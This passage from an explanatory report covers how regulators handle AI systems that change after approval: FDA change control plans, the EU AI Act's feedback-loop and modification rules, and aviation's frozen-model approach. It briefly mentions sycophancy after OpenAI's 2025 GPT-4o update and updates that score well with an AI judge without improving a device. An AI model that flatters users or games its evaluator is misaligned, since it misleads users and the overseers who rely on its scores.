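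A company can fix an urgent fault quickly with a rollback or a narrow change, as OpenAI did when it changed GPT-4o's system prompt, and test ordinary updates for longer. It can also test several updates at the same time, so that a week of testing delays each one without reducing how many it ships. Parallel testing works less well for a system that trains on its users' reactions, because each version would train on data from an older version and might overcorrect, as Cursor warns.

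In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the agents with safeguards rejected many good updates but still did better on unseen episodes than those with the open rule. The difference was 0.37 points under familiar conditions and 1.42 points under changed ones.

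## What regulators require of systems that change after approval

Regulators normally approve one version of a product, but a system that keeps learning changes after approval. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) describes this problem in medical AI, where regulators designed approval for a "frozen artifact." The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The European Union's AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems set out changes in advance and requires them to deal with feedback loops. Aviation authorities have concentrated on systems that stop learning before they are used in flight.

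### The FDA's change control plans

A manufacturer normally needs the FDA's permission for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer that retrained a model every month might have to apply 12 times a year. A December 2022 law lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

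FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance. It replaced a December 2024 version with the same title. Both recommend a plan with three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol explains how it will develop, test and release each change, and which results the change must achieve.
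- The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of the changes and how the manufacturer will control the risks.

According to FDA slides, the impact assessment has to cover the changes together as well as one by one. This is sensible, since OpenAI had judged each change in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o beneficial when it tested them separately.

*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that planned changes must be specific, verifiable and within the device's intended use. A plan could therefore cover retraining scan-reading software on images from new hospitals, but not using it to look for a different disease. In the plan, the manufacturer also states how often it will update the device, how it will monitor it and when it will roll back an update.

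The FDA accepts both continuous and periodic updating in principle. Its guidance covers automatic changes, which software makes without human review, and manual changes, which a person decides on. The manufacturer must say which it intends. It must also say whether all devices will change in the same way or each will adapt to its own hospital or patients, as Healthcare Dive reports. Local adaptation multiplies the versions that need testing. For example, monthly updates at 100 hospitals would produce 1,200 versions a year. A plan for such changes is still "not blanket permission for autonomous learning," according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*.

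With automatic updates, the tests in the protocol have to catch every problem, because nobody reviews the new version before patients are exposed to it. Suppose an update passes if a test shows with 97.5% confidence that the device's sensitivity is above a limit. An update exactly at the limit should fail, but has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If 12 monthly updates are all at the limit and each is tested on a new sample, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975¹², or 26%.

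If an update fails its tests, the manufacturer can keep the old version, and the FDA doesn't count this as a departure from the plan. Releasing the update anyway would be a departure, which under the December 2024 text would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded," and the FDA could seek its seizure or a court order. A significant change that isn't in the plan probably needs a new application, as does a change to the plan itself.

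The FDA does most of its review before the first update exists, because it does not intend to re-review updates that follow the plan. The manufacturer records each update, tells users about changes that affect them, and includes a summary in any later application.

Many devices reach the US market by being shown to be substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change control plan, manufacturers must compare the new device with the version that the FDA authorized before any changes under the plan. This rule protects against slow decline. However, a changed version can become the reference for later devices once it has obtained its own clearance.

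### A lung-disease tool updated under its plan

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, without surgery. The FDA authorized a change control plan with the original device, and *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under that plan.

The updated version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient's data could appear in more than one of the training, tuning and test sets, and the final test used a locked set. Before deployment, the developer also had to show that the new version was no worse than the previous one for subgroups of patients, within a permitted margin.

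Keeping the original targets prevents a series of updates from lowering overall performance. The subgroup check is weaker because it compares each version only with the one before. Suppose each update is allowed to lose 3 points of sensitivity in a subgroup that makes up 10% of patients. After four updates, sensitivity could fall by 12 points in that subgroup but only 1.2 points overall, and a small improvement among other patients would offset the overall drop. A plan could prevent this by also comparing performance in every subgroup with that of the original device.

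Fibresolve is also an easy case. Its model stays fixed between updates, and its results for earlier patients don't change how a new patient's lungs look on a scan. Those results may change which patients doctors send for scans, but this feedback is probably much weaker than with a model that prompts treatment or learns from ratings.

### How manufacturers have used the plans

Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorized in 2024, 28 (16.7%) had a change control plan, 15 of them in radiology, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Most of these authorizations came before the final guidance of December 2024, so the share may have risen since. By mid-2025, the FDA had authorized more than 1,247 AI devices, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*.

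These figures count plans rather than updates, so they don't show how many manufacturers have changed a device under a plan or whether patients benefited. Only 43.5% of the public summaries for the 168 devices reported patients' sex, and only 15.5% reported their race or ethnicity. Outsiders therefore often can't tell which patients the original test covered, let alone whether an update still works for them.

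*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, supports the plans and warns that without them, regulatory bottlenecks would delay improvements to surgical software. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls the plans the "standout innovation" in the FDA's rules for AI devices. But it finds that the FDA's review before release is stronger than its monitoring afterwards, and that most devices so far are narrow systems whose performance reviewers can still assess. As of April 2026, the FDA had authorized no generative AI device. Experience with the plans therefore comes mostly from systems that are much easier to test than a chat assistant.

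### Feedback loops and planned changes in the EU AI Act

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Their developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence a system's future inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such feedback loops that remain.

Predictive policing, the standard example of a feedback loop, fits this description well. It is less clear that the article covers sycophancy, because a flattering answer may be bad for the user without being "biased" in the usual legal sense, which concerns unfair treatment of groups. The article sets no numerical limit, so developers will depend on technical standards for detail, and those are late.

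Article 43(4) requires a high-risk system to pass a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, changes don't count as substantial if the developer determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

This resembles the FDA's approach, but often no outsider reviews the plan. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, notes that biometric systems are currently the only ones on the Act's list of sensitive uses that may require an outside body's involvement. The developer of a hiring or credit model can therefore both write and assess the list of permitted changes. Medical AI differs because many devices already need an outside assessment under device law. The amendments also create a category for "AI systems that learn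 from their environment," so an outside body will have to specify that it is qualified to assess them.

EU device law itself is less specific. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) points out that the law doesn't explicitly distinguish systems that adapt from those that don't, although manufacturers must describe planned modifications and keep monitoring their devices.

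Article 72 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life and to check that it still meets the requirements. The 2026 amendments dropped a planned binding template for this monitoring and instead require the European Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the duty to monitor remains.

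Another amendment makes it easier to find feedback loops that disadvantage particular groups. Developers may now use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias in systems that are not high-risk as well as in those that are, where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. The text mentions cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. The amendment permits these bias checks but does not require them.

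### When the EU rules take effect

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The amendments postponed them to December 2, 2027, for systems on the list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 15(4) therefore doesn't bind anyone yet. Articles 43 and 72 are outside the postponed sections, but they apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk were also postponed. In practice, all three articles should take effect on the same dates.

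Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. Suppose a company starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 and retrains it every month. A recital in the original Act equates a significant change with a substantial modification, which the Act defines, in part, as a change that the developer did not plan in the initial conformity assessment. The hiring tool never had such an assessment, so it is unclear whether ordinary retraining would end its exemption. If it doesn't, the tool could learn from its users for years without having to comply with Article 15(4). Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed.

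The list of sensitive uses covers a general chat assistant only if its developer offers it for one of those uses. These articles would therefore probably not apply to an update like OpenAI's in April 2025, even after 2027.

### Fixed and learning systems in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both distinguish models fixed before use from models that learn in operation. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only models that developers train beforehand and freeze at approval. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance calls the two kinds "learned" and "learning" AI and favours an incremental approach. Learned AI is the easier place to start because engineers can test the same version that will fly. Neither document sets out a complete route to approval for aircraft systems that keep learning in flight.

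Manufacturers can still learn from experience by collecting flight data, retraining a model on the ground and seeking approval for the new version. Updates are slower this way, but manufacturers always know which version is in the air.

The EU's AI Act applies to aircraft only indirectly. Under the 2026 amendments, the European Commission must take the Act's main technical requirements into account when it writes aviation rules about AI safety components. Those requirements include Article 15(4), which addresses the risk of feedback loops in systems that keep learning. The exemption for planned changes in Article 43(4), which makes such systems easier to update, is in a different part of the Act, so the Commission has no duty to adopt it.

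| | Before release | After release | When a limit is crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | The FDA reviews the planned changes, the tests and the required results. | The manufacturer tests and records each update. | The manufacturer keeps the old version or submits a new application. |
| EU AI Act, from 2027 or 2028 | The developer documents planned changes and reduces feedback loops. Some systems need an outside assessment. | The developer monitors performance throughout the system's life. | The developer corrects the fault. An unplanned substantial change needs a new assessment. |
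| Aviation | The authority approves a fixed version. | The manufacturer and operators report problems in service. | The manufacturer seeks approval for a corrected version. |

### When users react in unplanned ways

A plan can limit the manufacturer's changes to a system but not how people respond to it. If users bring harder problems or stop checking the answers, no planned update or new assessment is due, because the manufacturer has changed nothing. The email assistant described at the start did worse in use than in testing even though its model hadn't changed. Freezing a model, as in aviation, doesn't prevent this, because people also adapt to a system that stays the same.

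An update can also harm patients even if it follows its plan exactly. Suppose a plan requires the manufacturer of a hospital alert system to retrain the model whenever its precision falls below 30%. In the earlier hospital example, successful treatment pushed precision well below that, and a model retrained on the new records stopped flagging the patients it had been helping. Such a model would match recent outcomes and pass its tests.

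The FDA recommends that test data generally come from several sites other than those that supplied the training data. Testing at other hospitals could reveal the fault if they didn't use the alerts, because similar patients there would deteriorate far more often than the new version predicts. But hospitals without the alerts become harder to find as the product spreads. The plan would need to require test sites without the alerts, or a holdout group where that is ethical.

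Regulators mainly rely on monitoring to catch problems that a manufacturer didn't foresee in its plan. The 2022 law allows the FDA to require a manufacturer to give notice when a device doesn't work as intended under its plan. The FDA also issued draft guidance in 2025 that discusses monitoring for data drift, according to *From Bench to Bedside*. But *Beyond P-Values* (2026) argues that current guidance doesn't specify how to measure safety and effectiveness over time. It proposes continuing limits on three quantities: changes in calibration, the risk of especially bad outcomes, and cumulative regret, which is the total loss compared with a better choice of action. Systems that stay well within the limits could have less frequent reviews.

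Numerical limits would make a decline in performance harder to ignore, but stable calibration is a poor requirement for a model that prompts treatment. Given van Amsterdam and colleagues' result on calibration, a regulator who required calibration to stay stable could penalize a warning system for preventing harm.

Monitoring data can also mislead regulators who use them to compare versions. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in US reports on automated driving. Crash counts alone don't measure risk, because a company that drives more miles has more opportunities to crash. Similarly, if incident reports about a medical device rise from 20 to 40 while its use triples, the number of reports per use has fallen by a third. Dividing incidents by uses corrects for this, but not for harm that users don't notice or don't want to report,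 such as flattery.

Generative systems add a further difficulty because developers increasingly use a language model to judge which update is better. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on change control plans sets no validation thresholds for such judges. A 2026 FDA discussion paper on generative AI devices asks how a machine supervisor should itself be evaluated, but doesn't say what evidence should support a change that a judge selected. *When evaluation becomes intervention* proposes that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation of each such change. This would guard against updates that score well with the judge without improving the device, but it would be hard to do for updates only hours apart.

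A plan can prepare for users' reactions without predicting them. The manufacturer of the alert system could commit to suspending retraining whenever clinicians' response to alerts moves outside the range seen in testing. In the example, retraining would stop as soon as clinicians began treating far more of the flagged patients, and the manufacturer would have to find out why precision had fallen. This works only for reactions that somebody measures. It is also more useful for a device updated once a year than for one that changes several times a day, because investigators need time to find the cause.

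Stopping further updates doesn't help people already affected by a bad one. Mukundan and colleagues propose that when the evidence behind an AI system's claims fails, the institution should narrow use of the system, gather more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider the decisions that relied on it. A hospital could restore the earlier alert model within hours, but it would also have to find the patients the newer version failed to flag.
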